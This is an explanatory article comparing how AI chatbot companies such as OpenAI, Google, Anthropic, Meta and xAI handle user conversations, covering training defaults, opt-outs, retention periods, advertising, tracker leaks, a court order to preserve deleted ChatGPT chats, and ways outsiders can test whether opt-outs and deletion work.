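- **Images.** In the text, Google may train on images that users upload. In the table of training data, Google has a "No", which is supposed to mean that the company explicitly denied it. Google's March 2025 page listed images among the data it used to develop machine learning, so the text is almost certainly right.
- **Amazon and teenagers.** The researchers write that Amazon allows users aged 13 and over, but the table has a "No" for such accounts. This affects a headline result, that four of the six companies appear to train on children's chats. The four seem to be Amazon, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Without Amazon, and without Google, which required teenagers to opt in, only Meta and OpenAI remain, and the evidence for both is silence.
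- **Anthropic's change.** In a footnote, the researchers describe Anthropic as moving from opt-out to opt-in. The move was in the other direction, as the text makes clear and as Wheeler (2025), in *Claude.ai switches to opt-out consent model for personal data usage*, recorded at the time.

The footnote's mistake is understandable, because people use "opt-in" and "opt-out" in confusing ways. King and colleagues sometimes write "opt-in by default" to mean that a company has already opted everyone in, which most people call opt-out. The simplest way to avoid the confusion is to describe what happens to a user who never changes the settings.

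The version that King and colleagues published in conference proceedings in October 2025 has the same tables and the same contradictions. The contradictions don't undermine the main result, since five companies' own documents support it, but anyone quoting a single cell of the table should check its source page first.

### What a policy can't establish

A privacy policy shows what a company says it does, or what it reserves the right to do. King and colleagues sometimes go further, arguing that companies that write "may" are training on chats unless they explicitly deny it. This is probably true of most of them, because conversations are valuable and companies rarely ask for permissions they don't want. But a company could equally write "may" if it trains on a small sample, has paused, or hasn't started. Finding out how many chats went into a particular model would require internal records,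 a regulator's findings or testimony from staff.

Statements in a privacy policy are more credible when they make the company look worse. There is little reason to doubt a company that says it trains on chats unless users opt out. Its claim that it removes personal details first deserves less trust, because it makes the company look better and is much harder to check. The same is true of a promise that opting out stops training, which needs separate testing.

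A policy's failure to mention a practice is the weakest evidence that the company doesn't do it. Google's policies didn't mention licensing training data from other companies, though the press had reported that Google licensed data from Reddit. By examining Nova itself, the researchers also found that when users shared chats, Amazon removed their names and posted the chats where search engines could index them. None of the policies explained how a company stores chat histories before training, or when it separates them from the user's identity.

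Finally, a policy study goes out of date quickly. Several companies changed their documents while the researchers were still working.

### Defaults and opt-outs in late 2026

The table below updates the comparison and adds xAI, which makes the chatbot Grok. The entries for OpenAI, Google and Anthropic come mainly from the companies' own documents. Those for Microsoft, Meta and xAI come largely from a journalist's check of their settings, which is weaker evidence. Amazon's entries still date from the Stanford study.

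| Company | Trains on personal chats by default | How to refuse | How long it keeps ordinary chats | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Yes | Turn off "Improve the model for everyone" | Until the user deletes them, then usually up to 30 days | OpenAI, 2026 |
| Google | Yes, for adults | Turn off Keep Activity | 18 months, or 3 months, 36 months or no limit if the user chooses | Google, 2026; default as of March 2025 |
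| Anthropic | Yes | Turn off the training setting under Privacy | 30 days, or five years if the user allows training | Anthropic, 2025 and 2026 |
| Microsoft | Yes | Turn off "Training on conversation activity" | Not indefinitely, as of 2025 | Tom's Guide; King and colleagues |
| Meta | Yes | No simple setting in the US; a formal objection in the EU and UK | As long as Meta needs them, as of 2025 | Tom's Guide; King and colleagues |
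| xAI | Yes | Turn off training in Grok's Data Controls | Unclear | Tom's Guide |
| Amazon | Probably | None specified | No stated limit | King and colleagues, 2025 |

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risks, had reached the same conclusion about xAI in July 2025. Its *Indicator User Privacy* (2025) lists six of the seven companies it compared, including xAI and the Chinese company DeepSeek, as training on users' inputs by default. The exception was Anthropic, which then still used opt-in. However, the institute's evidence for xAI was a 2024 news article, so its finding doesn't add much to the journalist's check.

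Unlike most chatbot companies, xAI also trains its chatbot, Grok, on people's public posts, likes and interactions on the social network X, even if they have never opened Grok. Users have to turn that off separately in X's settings. At Meta, US users can only fill in a form meant for people whose personal data has appeared in an AI-generated answer, and Meta doesn't guarantee that it will act on the request. According to Tom's Guide, Meta also began using chatbot conversations to target advertising in late 2025, and users can't opt out of that use.

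#### Exceptions to the opt-outs

A one-word table entry also leaves out many details on the companies' newer pages. OpenAI's main switch covers ChatGPT conversations, but the company has separate controls for voice recordings and for its video app, Sora. Its coding tool, Codex, has another setting for extra material from the user's coding environment, and neither of OpenAI's main opt-outs changes it. OpenAI may also train on personal-account sessions in Daybreak, its program for people doing sensitive security work, even if the user has turned the main switch off. It says this helps strengthen its safeguards against cyber misuse.

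Google's exception is broader and easier to miss. Google writes that users' Gemini settings, which include Keep Activity (formerly Gemini Apps Activity), don't control its processing of chats "to create anonymized data to improve Google services". Google doesn't explain there what the anonymized data contains or whether it trains models on it. A checker should record this as a separate permission that still applies after a user opts out. Users who opt out by turning off Keep Activity also can't connect Gemini to Gmail, Google Docs and Google's other Workspace apps.

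The companies also treat material from connected apps differently. If someone shares a picture from Google Photos with Gemini while Keep Activity is on, Google uses it to improve its services. Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?* says the company leaves raw content from connected services such as Google Drive out of its training data, unless the user copies it into the conversation.

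On the same page, Anthropic writes that it will use chats to improve its models if "you choose to allow us", which sounds like opt-in. But in the privacy policy that took effect on July 8, 2026, Anthropic writes that it may train on users' inputs and the model's outputs "unless you opt out through your account settings". ConductAtlas, a website that compares versions of company policies, has preserved this wording. Both statements could be accurate if Anthropic shows every user the choice before training on anything. But only the policy's wording covers a user who never makes a choice, so that is the version to record.

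## Tracing promises that changed

Until the autumn of 2025, Anthropic trained its models on a personal chat only if the user had opted in or the company had flagged the chat for breaking its rules, according to the Future of Life Institute. Its policy now allows training unless the user opts out. Today's policy alone doesn't show that anything changed, and a reader who remembers the old rule may think the company is breaking it. To find out whether a company broke a promise or revised it, a researcher needs dated copies of both policies and some idea of when the practice changed.

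Old versions of a policy can matter in court too. In August 2026 OpenAI asked a judge to dismiss a privacy lawsuit, according to MediaPost's *OpenAI Pushes Judge To Throw Out Privacy Suit* (2026). The company argued that the plaintiff had consented to its terms and privacy policy, where it disclosed that third parties might receive users' prompts. The strength of that argument depends partly on what the policy contained when the plaintiff was using ChatGPT.

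### Finding and comparing the versions

The company's own archive is the best place to start. Anthropic links to every earlier version of its privacy policy, and OpenAI links to the previous version at the top of the current one. Anthropic also publishes a change log with a short summary of each update. A log makes edited passages easier to find, but the company decides how to describe the changes. For example, Anthropic leaves out of its September 2025 entry the move from opt-in to opt-out that Wheeler recorded.

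Companies sometimes edit an announcement after publishing it. Anthropic's *Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy* (2025) is dated August 28 and gives existing users until October 8 to decide. But on September 17 a law firm told clients that the deadline was September 28, in Goldfarb's *Updates to Anthropic's Claude AI Terms and Privacy Policy* (2025). Anthropic's log records the change of date. The extension was good for users, but anyone who reads only the announcement will assume that they had six weeks from the start, rather than the one month they were first given.

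Even the effective date can be hard to establish. For this change, Goldfarb gave August 28, Wheeler gave September 25, and Anthropic's log lists September 28 and then October 8. August 28 is partly right, because the new terms applied immediately to anyone who accepted them that day. It is safer to record the dates of the announcement, the notice to users and the change taking effect separately, along with the date the practice began if anyone outside the company knows it.

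Tracking sites automatically save copies of policies and flag the differences, but their alerts need checking. ConductAtlas' *OpenAI Privacy Policy* (2026) reported on May 5 that OpenAI had removed its disclosures about advertisers' data and users' ad settings. It also noted that the title had changed from "US privacy policy" to "Privacy policy" and that a reference to a Korean addendum had appeared. The site's software had most likely saved another region's version, since OpenAI's US policy of May 18 still contained both disclosures. ConductAtlas' later log marks the May 5 entry "No material change detected". Three later entries list the same number of changes as that one (two additions, six removals and ten modifications), and OpenAI is unlikely to have made the same edit four times.

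A tracker can also mistake a restored promise for a new one. ConductAtlas recorded on May 2 that OpenAI had added a statement about not using sensitive data to infer things about users. WIRED's *OpenAI Enables Marketing Cookies by Default for Free ChatGPT Users* reported that the statement was an old one, which OpenAI had dropped when it rewrote the policy on April 30. After WIRED asked about the removal, OpenAI called it an error and put a similar sentence back.

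News reports can make the same mistake. PPC Land's *OpenAI's privacy policy now lets advertisers send purchase data* (2026) lists "search and shopping providers" as a new group of companies that could receive users' data after the April rewrite. But the phrase was already in the earlier policy, which WIRED had saved.

### Judging a revision

A revised commitment can still be unfair to users. The worst problem is often how it treats data collected before the change, so a checker should look for wording that limits the new rule to new chats.

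Notice of a change can come too late or be too easy to miss. If an email arrives after the effective date, users have had no time to delete their chats or leave before the change applies. The company may also have preselected the answer it wants. The only good evidence of that is a screenshot taken before the user touches anything, because the company can truthfully say the screen offers a choice whichever answer is preselected.

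### Anthropic's 2025 consumer terms

Before the change, Anthropic had told consumers it would delete their chats within 30 days, though it could keep flagged ones for up to two years, as Loizos (2025) reported in *Anthropic users face a new choice*. The company had adopted the 30-day period in an earlier revision, which it announced in *Updates to our Acceptable Use Policy*.

The August 2025 change covered Anthropic's Free plan and its paid personal plans, Pro and Max. It also covered sessions in Claude Code, the company's programming tool, under those accounts. Anthropic exempted its services for workplaces, governments and education, as well as its API, including access through Amazon's or Google's cloud.

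New users made the choice when they signed up. Existing users saw a pop-up, which ICAI's *Anthropic's Claude to Begin AI Training on User Chats by Default* describes as having a prominent "Accept" button and a smaller switch labeled "Help improve Claude". Anthropic had already turned the switch on. What happened next depended on what the user did:

| What an existing user did | What happened to their chats |
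|---|---|
| Pressed "Accept" and left the switch on | Anthropic could train on new and resumed chats and keep them for five years |
| Turned the switch off and pressed "Accept" | Anthropic kept to 30 days and didn't train on chats, with exceptions such as flagged chats and feedback |
| Pressed "Not now" | Nothing changed until the deadline, after which the user had to choose in order to keep using Claude |
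| Never came back | Old chats stayed out of training |

Anthropic describes this as a choice that users make, while King and colleagues, in the Stanford comparison, count the company among those that train by default. Both descriptions have a basis. Users had to go through a screen that offered a choice before they could keep using Claude, and people who ignored the pop-up and stayed away were not enrolled. But users who pressed the biggest button without reading the rest had agreed to training. "Opt-out by default" is the more useful description because it reflects what happens to people in a hurry. Anthropic could have shown two equal buttons with neither selected, which would have been just as quick to use and given the company better evidence of what people wanted.

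Under Europe's GDPR, a pre-ticked box doesn't count as consent. But Anthropic's policy didn't depend on consent alone. Wheeler notes that it also cited a "legitimate interest" in making sure AI has a positive impact on society.

#### Old chats and longer storage

The new terms applied only to new or resumed chats, so Anthropic mostly left old data alone. But if someone reopened a conversation from 2024 to ask one more question, it seems Anthropic could train on the 2024 messages too, because the data it may use for training includes "the entire related conversation". Starting a new chat would avoid this, but the user would have to know that.

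Anthropic extended the retention period from 30 days to five years for users who allowed training. The five-year period also applies to feedback, even from users who turned training off. If one of them presses the thumbs-down button, Anthropic keeps the whole conversation for up to five years.

Anthropic gave two main reasons for the change. It expected users' chats to make future models better at coding, analysis and reasoning. It also expected the chats to help its systems detect misuse, such as scams, and flag fewer harmless conversations.

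The argument about misuse has some merit. Anthropic could already learn from flagged chats, but a classifier also needs ordinary chats that resemble bad ones, such as a nurse asking about overdoses. That doesn't explain why the switch had to be on by default, and Anthropic's only explanation for the five-year storage period was that longer storage would support model development and safety work. When Loizos's publication, TechCrunch, asked what had prompted the move, the company referred it to the announcement.

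Anthropic announced the change before it took effect, asked each active user to choose, and excluded closed chats, so this was a revised commitment. The strongest criticism is that the switch was preselected.

### Meta's use of chats for advertising

On October 1, 2025, Meta announced that it would use people's text and voice conversations with its AI features to choose the posts and ads they see on its platforms. Meta (2025) gave the example of someone who chats about hiking and then sees hiking groups, friends' posts about trails or ads for boots. The company began notifying users by email and in its apps on October 7, ten weeks before the change took effect on December 16.

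Users had very little choice, however. Roytburg (2025) reported in *Meta just tied your private AI chats to its ad business* that the only way to keep chats out of ad targeting was to stop using Meta AI. Under the heading "You're in Control", Meta pointed users to its Ads Preferences, which let them adjust the ads they see, but it didn't offer these settings as a way to stop it from using chats. WhatsApp users had somewhat more protection. If they hadn't linked WhatsApp to their other accounts through Meta's Accounts Center, their WhatsApp chats with Meta AI wouldn't affect what they saw on Facebook or Instagram.

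Meta announced the change for "most regions" without naming the others. It said it hoped to offer the feature everywhere soon, so a checker can treat the exclusion as temporary. Meta also didn't specify whether it would use chats from before December 16.

Meta did say that it doesn't target ads using what people tell Meta AI about their health, religion, politics, philosophy, sexual orientation, race or ethnicity, or union membership. The bakery worker's question about a rash would fall under health, but a question about whether the bakery could fire someone for complaining wouldn't clearly fit any of these subjects. Many conversations would mix the two. The promise also covers only ads, although Meta uses chats to recommend posts and videos too. Outsiders can't see how Meta sorts conversations by subject, so they can't currently verify that it keeps the promise.

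Christy Harris, a privacy manager at Meta, defended the change by telling reporters that users already assumed their chats influenced their ads, and that Meta wanted to be "super transparent" before it took effect. But the linguist Emily Bender told Roytburg that people confide in chatbots because of an "illusion of privacy". Neither cited a survey in the article. If Harris was right, it would be harder to argue that Meta had misled users, though those who expected the practice may not have agreed to it.

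On October 30, a coalition of 36 privacy, consumer and children's groups wrote to the FTC asking it to stop the plan. According to EPIC's *Advocates Urge FTC to Halt Meta's Plan to Use AI Chatbot Data* (2025), they wanted the agency to suspend the program while it investigated, enforce its existing orders against Meta and make the company disclose its risk assessments. They also wanted the FTC to finish long-pending changes to its 2020 order, including a proposed ban on making money from minors' data. Meta declined to comment on the letter, Smalley reported in *Coalition calls on FTC to block Meta from using chatbot interactions*.

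EPIC (the Electronic Privacy Information Center) also wrote that Meta had given no assurances of heightened privacy safeguards, overlooking the excluded subjects. The groups' criticism of the missing opt-in was better supported. Their public statement didn't cite an earlier promise by Meta to keep chats out of advertising, so it doesn't show a broken commitment. But a practice can count as unfair under the FTC's rule even if the company announced it clearly.

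### OpenAI's advertising promises

On January 16, before it had any ads, OpenAI promised in *Our approach to advertising and expanding access to ChatGPT* (2026) that ads would not influence ChatGPT's answers, that conversations would stay private from advertisers and that it would never sell them users' data. It also promised that users would be able to turn off personalization and would always have some way to avoid ads. OpenAI began testing ads in the United States on February 9, for adults logged in to the Free plan or the $8-a-month Go plan.

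"Private from advertisers" limits what advertisers receive but lets OpenAI use the chats itself. According to OpenAI's *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026), the company matched ads to the topic of the conversation, the user's past chats and their earlier reactions to ads. Advertisers received only totals, such as views or clicks. Someone planning dinner might see an ad for a meal kit, but the meal-kit company wouldn't learn what they had typed. This is consistent with the January promise, though some users probably took "private" to mean more.

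The promise about children has a similar limit. OpenAI said it would keep ads out of an account if the user reported being under 18 or the company predicted it. PPC Land reported that OpenAI began showing ads to logged-out users in April, and the promise doesn't cover a 15-year-old without an account. OpenAI says on its help page *Ads in ChatGPT* that ads for logged-out users are suitable for all audiences.

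#### The April 2026 reversal

The clearest reversal concerned OpenAI's advertising of its own products on other companies' sites. In its old US privacy policy, which WIRED saved, OpenAI said it did not process personal data for "targeted advertising" as state privacy laws define the term. OpenAI's *Korea privacy policy* (2026), dated April 1, contains the same sentence. In the US policy of April 30, OpenAI said it may share limited data with marketing partners and that some state laws call this targeted advertising.

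OpenAI says on a help page that the data it shares includes cookie IDs, IP addresses, scrambled versions of email addresses and phone numbers, and facts such as whether someone has signed up for the free plan. A social network can match these to its own users and show them an ad for a paid plan. OpenAI says it doesn't share conversations or uploaded files with these partners.

The old sentence used "targeted advertising" in its legal sense, which few ordinary readers would have understood. State laws generally use the term for ads based on what people do across different companies' sites and apps. Between February and April, OpenAI could therefore choose ads based on a person's past chats while stating that it did no targeted advertising.

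Whether OpenAI revised its old promise or broke it depends on when the sharing started. OpenAI told users by email, "We'll now use cookies to promote OpenAI products", which suggests that the sharing began with the new policy. But a spokesperson told WIRED that OpenAI had updated the policy "to clarify how this works". If OpenAI was clarifying an existing practice, its earlier denial was false. The email is the more specific statement, so "revised" is the better description unless evidence of earlier sharing turns up.

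Either way, OpenAI gave its users poor notice, whereas Meta had given its users ten weeks. WIRED dated OpenAI's email to Thursday, April 30, while MediaPost's *OpenAI To 'Promote' Own Products Via Your Browser Cookies* dated it to Friday. Battelle (2026) wrote in *OpenAI Plans on Marketing Its Way To Glory. Bonne Chance!* that his copy arrived early on Saturday. OpenAI probably sent the emails in batches, so some people heard about the policy two days after its date.

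OpenAI also seems to have turned the marketing setting on by default for free users. WIRED found it already on in two free accounts and off in one Plus and one Enterprise account. The sample is tiny, but the pattern makes sense if OpenAI wants to sell subscriptions to people who don't have one.

#### Smaller edits

OpenAI's other changes are easier to miss. The table compares OpenAI's own dated texts, except for the older wording in the first row, which comes from WIRED's copy.

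| Subject | Earlier text | Later text |
|---|---|---|
| Targeted advertising on other sites | OpenAI doesn't do it (before April 30) | OpenAI may share limited data for it unless the user opts out (April 30) |
| Data from advertisers, such as purchases | OpenAI "may receive" it, for purposes including measuring and improving ads (May 18) | OpenAI receives it, for purposes including measuring and improving its services as a whole (September 10) |
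| Users' history with ads | Not listed (May 18) | OpenAI collects the ad history and interests of Free and Go users (September 10) |
| Which ad comes first | The one most relevant to the chat (February 9) | Relevance and advertisers' bids both count (October) |

In the second row, OpenAI dropped the word "may", changing a permission into a description of what it does. Outside evidence supports that description. In *ChatGPT now knows what you do on other websites via ad collector*, Buchodi (2026) captured web traffic in which code on advertisers' sites linked visits to a ChatGPT account. This doesn't contradict OpenAI's promise never to sell data to advertisers, because the data flows to OpenAI. In January the company hadn't mentioned collecting such data, so no promise covered the practice at that point.

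European users have stronger terms. *ChatGPT-Werbung* (Cornelißen, 2026) found that OpenAI's European policy requires consent for personalized ads but relies on legitimate interest for ads based on the current chat. According to OpenAI's help page, personalized ads aren't yet available in the European Economic Area or Switzerland, so the company published its rules there before introducing these ads.

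Anthropic has used the issue to set itself apart. It ran Super Bowl commercials mocking ads in chatbots the day before OpenAI's test began, according to Wigington Intelligence's *OpenAI's February 2026 Privacy Policy*. In July 2026 Anthropic told users that "Claude remains ad-free" and listed this among commitments that hadn't changed. The statement describes the present and doesn't rule out ads later. But if ads appeared in Claude while Anthropic was still making the statement, the company would have broken a commitment, and a dated copy of the statement would be the evidence.

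## Testing whether opt-outs and deletion work

Dated copies of a policy show what a company promised, but users who opt out of training mostly want to know whether the opt-out works. An outsider can test a little of this with an ordinary account.

The easiest way to test an opt-out is to turn the setting off, film the screen, and check that it is still off after a few weeks, an app update or a change of plan. Deletion takes longer to test, because the tester has to put a made-up phrase in a chat, delete the chat, and wait until the promised deletion date has passed before using the right of access under the GDPR or the CCPA to ask for everything the company holds on them. A tester can also record what the chatbot's web page sends to other companies while someone is typing.

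| Test | Result that counts against the company | What a clean result leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Check the setting again later | Training is on, though the user never touched it | Whether the company's training software follows the setting |
| Request the data after deleting a chat | The deleted chat comes back | Copies that the company de-identified, set aside for a lawsuit or left out of its reply |
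| Record the network traffic | Chat text, titles or email addresses go to another company | Anything the company's own servers pass on afterwards |

None of these tests can prove that a chat stayed out of training, because training happens later, on the company's machines, using copies of chats that outsiders can't inspect.

A more ambitious test would be to invent a fact, mention it only in chats on an opted-out account, and ask later models about it. If a model reproduced the fact, that would suggest the company had trained on those chats. Failure to reproduce it would show very little, since a single chat normally has almost no effect on a model. For comparison, the tester would need to put a second set of invented facts in accounts with training switched on. If later models couldn't reproduce those either, which seems likely, the test couldn't detect training at all.

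Even the company may find it hard to say whether it trained on a particular user's data. In September 2026 OpenAI published a proof that settled the Navier–Stokes problem, the question of whether the equations of fluid motion can break down. Two mathematicians, Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, had been working on closely related questions and putting their drafts into Codex, OpenAI's coding tool. Buckmaster asked OpenAI employees whether the company had trained the model on those sessions. They told him that it hadn't searched users' data. When he repeated the question about training, he "did not get an answer", according to his statement in Smithsonian magazine's *A.I. May Have Solved a Longstanding Math Problem With a Million-Dollar Prize*.

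OpenAI wrote in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) that nobody had accessed specific user data to solve the problem. It added that, "while unlikely, we cannot rule out" that de-identified data from the pair's use of its products had helped improve its models. A day later it told the New York Times that Buckmaster's Codex prompts from the previous two months could not possibly have influenced the system. The two statements are compatible because the second covers only one person, one product and two months. The dispute shows how much depends on the company's word, although it wasn't about a failed opt-out.

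### What audits of network traffic found

Researchers can record network traffic without a company's cooperation, so they have done it often. Their audits look for data leaks to other companies. None of those described below tested whether training opt-outs or deletion worked.

Most commercial websites load trackers, small programs from other companies that measure visits or help target ads. On a news site, a tracker records which article someone opened. A chatbot often gives each conversation its own page, with a title that summarizes what the user asked, so the same tracker can record a title showing that someone is worried about a rash from work.

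In *Tracking Conversations*, Jazlan, Vekaria and colleagues (2026) typed "pregnancy test near me" into 20 popular chatbots. They searched the resulting network traffic for the prompt, the chat's title and web address, and the user's name and email address, including encoded versions of each. Seventeen chatbots sent data to at least one outside company, and fifteen sent the chat's address or ID. Three smaller services, Genspark, SeaArt and ChatOn, sent readable parts of both the question and the answer to Microsoft Clarity, a tool that lets a site's owner replay a visit. All three named some data recipients in their privacy policies but left out Clarity.

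The better-known chatbots did less badly. Claude sent a page title containing a keyword from the prompt to Intercom, the company behind its customer-support window. It also sent the user's name and email address, though the user never opened that window. Anthropic's policy did list a broad set of outside companies. Gemini contacted no outside company, partly because Google owns the analytics service it uses. It sent page titles to Google Analytics, which the researchers counted as in-house.

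Jazlan and colleagues also tried the private mode on the seven chatbots that had one, and found that no outside company received chat content or identifying details. The companies hadn't promised this, since their notices mainly covered storage, training and personalization.

In May 2026, Bekos, Tsouvalas and colleagues ran longer sessions on 42 chatbots, including 17 for education, health or legal questions (*Penny for Your Prompts*, 2026). On the general-purpose ones, they created an account, asked about the weather, asked for a dentist in a new chat, and then moved between the two chats. They asked the specialized ones more sensitive questions, such as about anxiety or immigration status. Of the 42 chatbots, 21 sent conversation titles to trackers, and nine sent prompts word for word. For 15 of the 21, the same company received both the user's email address and the title or prompt.

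ChatGPT, one of the 21, sent titles to Meta and email addresses to Google. OpenAI says on a help page that it doesn't share conversations with its marketing partners. A title like "Rash from bakery flour" isn't the conversation itself, but it reveals the part most people would want to hide. Whether OpenAI broke a commitment depends on whether a title counts as part of a conversation and whether the help page was already up in May. Grok sent titles to Google. OpenAI and xAI had both removed these trackers by the researchers' second round of tests, so anyone repeating the test now could find no sharing and wrongly conclude that there never was any.

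In the second round, Bekos and colleagues tested individual actions on nine of the services. All nine leaked a chat title when the user returned to an older chat, which a single-prompt test would miss. On Writesonic, a writing assistant, deleting a chat sent its title to Google Analytics.

Bekos and colleagues tested only free web accounts from one US location, with all tracking accepted and one session for each setup. Their list of 21 omits Claude, even though Jazlan and colleagues had found it sending a keyword a few weeks earlier. The most likely reason is that Bekos and colleagues searched for whole titles and prompts, though Anthropic may also have changed something in between.

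Both teams could see only what left the browser, so they could not detect data that a company forwards from its own servers. Microsoft's Copilot, for example, sends its Clarity data to a Copilot address first.

Browser assistants, which add a chatbot to whatever page the user has open, can access much more. *Big Help or Big Brother?* (Vekaria, Canino and colleagues, 2025) audited nine of them in Chrome. According to Jazlan and colleagues, the assistants shared page content, prompts and identifiers with trackers. Bekos and colleagues add that the assistants could capture what people typed into forms.

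These results are easy to overstate. Researchers at IMDEA Networks, an institute in Madrid, warned in 2026 that ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and Perplexity were leaking conversations to trackers. The blogger ndurner, in *LeakyLM*, objected that much of the evidence concerned web addresses, and that an address could open the chat only for Grok and some Perplexity setups. The researchers conceded that they had no evidence of trackers reading any conversations. The objection is fair, but it doesn't apply to services that send trackers the text of conversations.

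### Reports that ChatGPT's training setting had switched itself back on

On September 9 and 10, 2026, people on Hacker News, a forum popular with programmers, discussed ChatGPT's "Improve the model for everyone" switch. The person who started the thread reported turning it off, noting the date, and later finding it on again, according to The AI Downside's *ChatGPT Trains on Your Chats by Default* (2026). Another user said they had turned it off the week before and found it on that morning. A third said they found it on after resubscribing and updating the app. Several others, notably in the EU, replied that theirs had stayed off for months or years.

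An OpenAI employee replied in the thread that the company takes "painstaking care" over privacy and goes well beyond its legal duties, but didn't explain the reports. In a separate argument that week, a developer suggested that people might need to opt out both in the app and through OpenAI's privacy portal. Thomas Sottiaux of OpenAI called this "flatly false". OpenAI's documentation supports Sottiaux on which setting to use, but doesn't resolve the complaints in the thread that the setting had changed.

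Users may mistakenly think their training setting has changed for several reasons. OpenAI's *Does the "Improve the model for everyone" setting sync* explains that the setting belongs to the account, not the device, so a phone and a laptop should show the same setting if both use the same account. Someone with two accounts, perhaps one through Google and one through an email address, could turn training off in the first, open the second and think the setting had changed. People also misremember what they chose, and some misread technical clues. In *Bug fix*, a thread on OpenAI's community forum, a user took a cookie value called "isOptedOut" for the training setting, and another user replied that it seemed to control whether the site stored account details in a cookie.

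Changing plans is the most interesting possible cause, because one of the complaints described it and a tester could repeat it. If it does reset the opt-out, that is a fault, even if nobody at OpenAI intended it. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Hired Contractors To Review ChatGPT Chats* (2026) points out that opting out again doesn't remove chats that were eligible for training in the meantime, so even a short lapse could do lasting damage.

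#### How many accounts a test would need

Suppose a fault resets 1% of settings, each one independently of the others. Any single account then has a 99% chance of escaping, and the chance that all *n* accounts escape is 0.99 multiplied by itself *n* times. For a 95% chance of seeing at least one reset, the tester needs:

0.99ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(0.99) ≈ 298.1

That means 299 accounts. A fault affecting 10% of settings would need only 29, and one affecting 0.1% would need 2,995.

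If none of the 299 settings changed, the tester could be fairly confident that the reset rate was below 1%, but not that it was zero. A single reset would prove that the fault existed, but the rate could still be anywhere from about 0.01% to 1.9%.

The hard part is making the test accounts independent of each other. A bad update might reset every Android phone and no iPhones. Testing 299 accounts on iPhones would then be no better than testing one, so the tester should run a separate group for each suspected cause. Subscribing 299 accounts to the $8 Go plan for a month and then letting them lapse would cost about $2,400. Recruiting real users in different countries would probably work better, as long as each filmed the settings screen with the account name and plan visible.

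It's impossible to calculate a failure rate from the forum thread because nobody knows how many people checked their setting, found it off and didn't post. The thread also appeared just after the Navier–Stokes announcement had started an argument about training on chats, so an unusual number of people were probably checking. If ten million users believed they had opted out and one in 100,000 of them misremembered, a hundred people could sincerely complain about a fault that didn't exist. If the fault were real and affected 1% of those users, it would affect 100,000 people, but the thread might look much the same.

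OpenAI could presumably settle this by publishing, from its own logs, how many accounts had their training setting switch from off to on without the user changing it. Until it does, or someone runs a proper test, outsiders can't verify this part of its promise to respect opt-outs. If OpenAI did train on chats after such a reset, it would have broken its commitment, even if a bug caused the reset.

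### The order to keep deleted ChatGPT chats

For about four and a half months in 2025, OpenAI kept copies of chats that many ChatGPT users deleted, because a court had ordered it to. The chats still disappeared from the users' view as usual.

The order came in a copyright case that the New York Times and other news organizations brought against OpenAI and Microsoft. They wanted ChatGPT's logs as evidence and argued that people who used ChatGPT to get around paywalls were especially likely to delete their chats. In *The New York Times Company v. Microsoft Corporation et al*, the court recorded their allegation that OpenAI had been deleting a significant portion of its Free, Plus and Pro logs since December 27, 2023.

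At a conference on January 22, 2025, the court refused to order OpenAI to preserve everything, and asked whether the company could separate or anonymize the chats of users who wanted them deleted, according to Law360's *OpenAI: ChatGPT Output Preservation 'Unprecedented' Privacy Violation*. The news organizations asked again. On May 13 Magistrate Judge Ona Wang (2025), in *In re OpenAI Inc. Copyright Infringement Litig*, ordered the company to keep, and store separately, "all output log data that would otherwise be deleted", even if a user had requested the deletion or a privacy law required it. OpenAI asked for reconsideration, and Wang's order of May 16, 2025 denied the request but left the company free to try again.

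The programmer Willison (2025) noted that the order covered temporary chats, deleted chats and API output that OpenAI normally kept for 30 days. OpenAI told customers that the order didn't affect ChatGPT Enterprise, ChatGPT Edu or API customers with zero-data-retention agreements.

In June OpenAI took its objection to the district judge, Sidney Stein. In its filing in *The New York Times Company v. Microsoft Corporation et al* (2025), OpenAI called the order sweeping and unprecedented, and argued that the order forced it to "jettison its commitment" to let users control their data. Stein rejected the objection. He pointed out that OpenAI's user agreement allowed it to keep data for a legal process, according to *NYT to start searching deleted ChatGPT logs after beating OpenAI in court*.

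The two sides later agreed to end the arrangement, and the court approved this on October 9 in its *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI's Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York, 2025). OpenAI had been free to resume normal deletion since September 26. It still had to keep the logs it had already saved and data from accounts the New York Times had flagged, as Willison reported that month.

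In November 2025 Wang then ordered OpenAI to hand over 20 million de-identified consumer conversations that it had kept in the ordinary way. OpenAI described them as a random sample from December 2022 to November 2024. It argued that almost all of them were irrelevant to the case and offered to search for the relevant ones instead. Stein upheld the order in January 2026. People whose chats were in the sample had no say in this, and de-identification would only partly protect anyone who had described their own circumstances in detail.

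The fairest description is that OpenAI kept its deletion promise as written, while users lost most of the protection they thought it gave them. The promise made an exception for legal obligations, and a court order is the plainest example of one. OpenAI also fought the order and resumed deletion once the court allowed it, so its own phrase about jettisoning a commitment makes this sound more like a broken promise than it was. A company that wants to promise more than this has to avoid storing chats at all, because a court can't order it to preserve what it never stored.

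The case also shows that checking the chat history is not a reliable way to test deletion. A user who did this after deleting a chat that June would have wrongly concluded that deletion worked.

### Flagged chats, and why companies keep them

The two exceptions to prompt deletion are legal obligations and safety. ChatGPT still runs safety checks on conversations when the user has switched off training, according to Notebookcheck's explanation of the setting. A chat that fails those checks can be kept after the user asks to delete it.

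Anthropic gives the clearest figures, saying it may keep a flagged chat for up to two years and its classifier scores for that chat for up to seven. OpenAI lists security as an exception to its 30-day deletion period but doesn't say there how long it may keep the data. Google's three-year retention period covers chats that human reviewers have seen, whether or not abuse is suspected. As of 2025, it applied even if the user deleted the rest of their Gemini history.

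Companies have a decent reason not to delete everything promptly. A scammer might ask for a script on Monday and a translation on Thursday, then return the next week with a new account. Each request looks ordinary, and an investigator can connect them only if the earlier ones still exist. The users with the most to hide also have the strongest reason to delete their conversations. Prompt deletion could even hurt innocent users, since a company that has banned someone by mistake needs the text to work out what went wrong.

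Most flagged chats may well be harmless. Suppose, hypothetically, that one chat in 10,000 is dangerous, and a classifier catches 90% of those while wrongly flagging 0.1% of the rest. Out of a million chats, it would flag 90 dangerous ones and about 1,000 harmless ones. More than nine in ten of the people whose chats the company kept for two years would have done nothing wrong. They would include many nurses, novelists and worried parents, whose flagged conversations are often the ones they would least want anyone to keep. Once the company has stored those chats, a court can order it to produce them for a case unrelated to safety.

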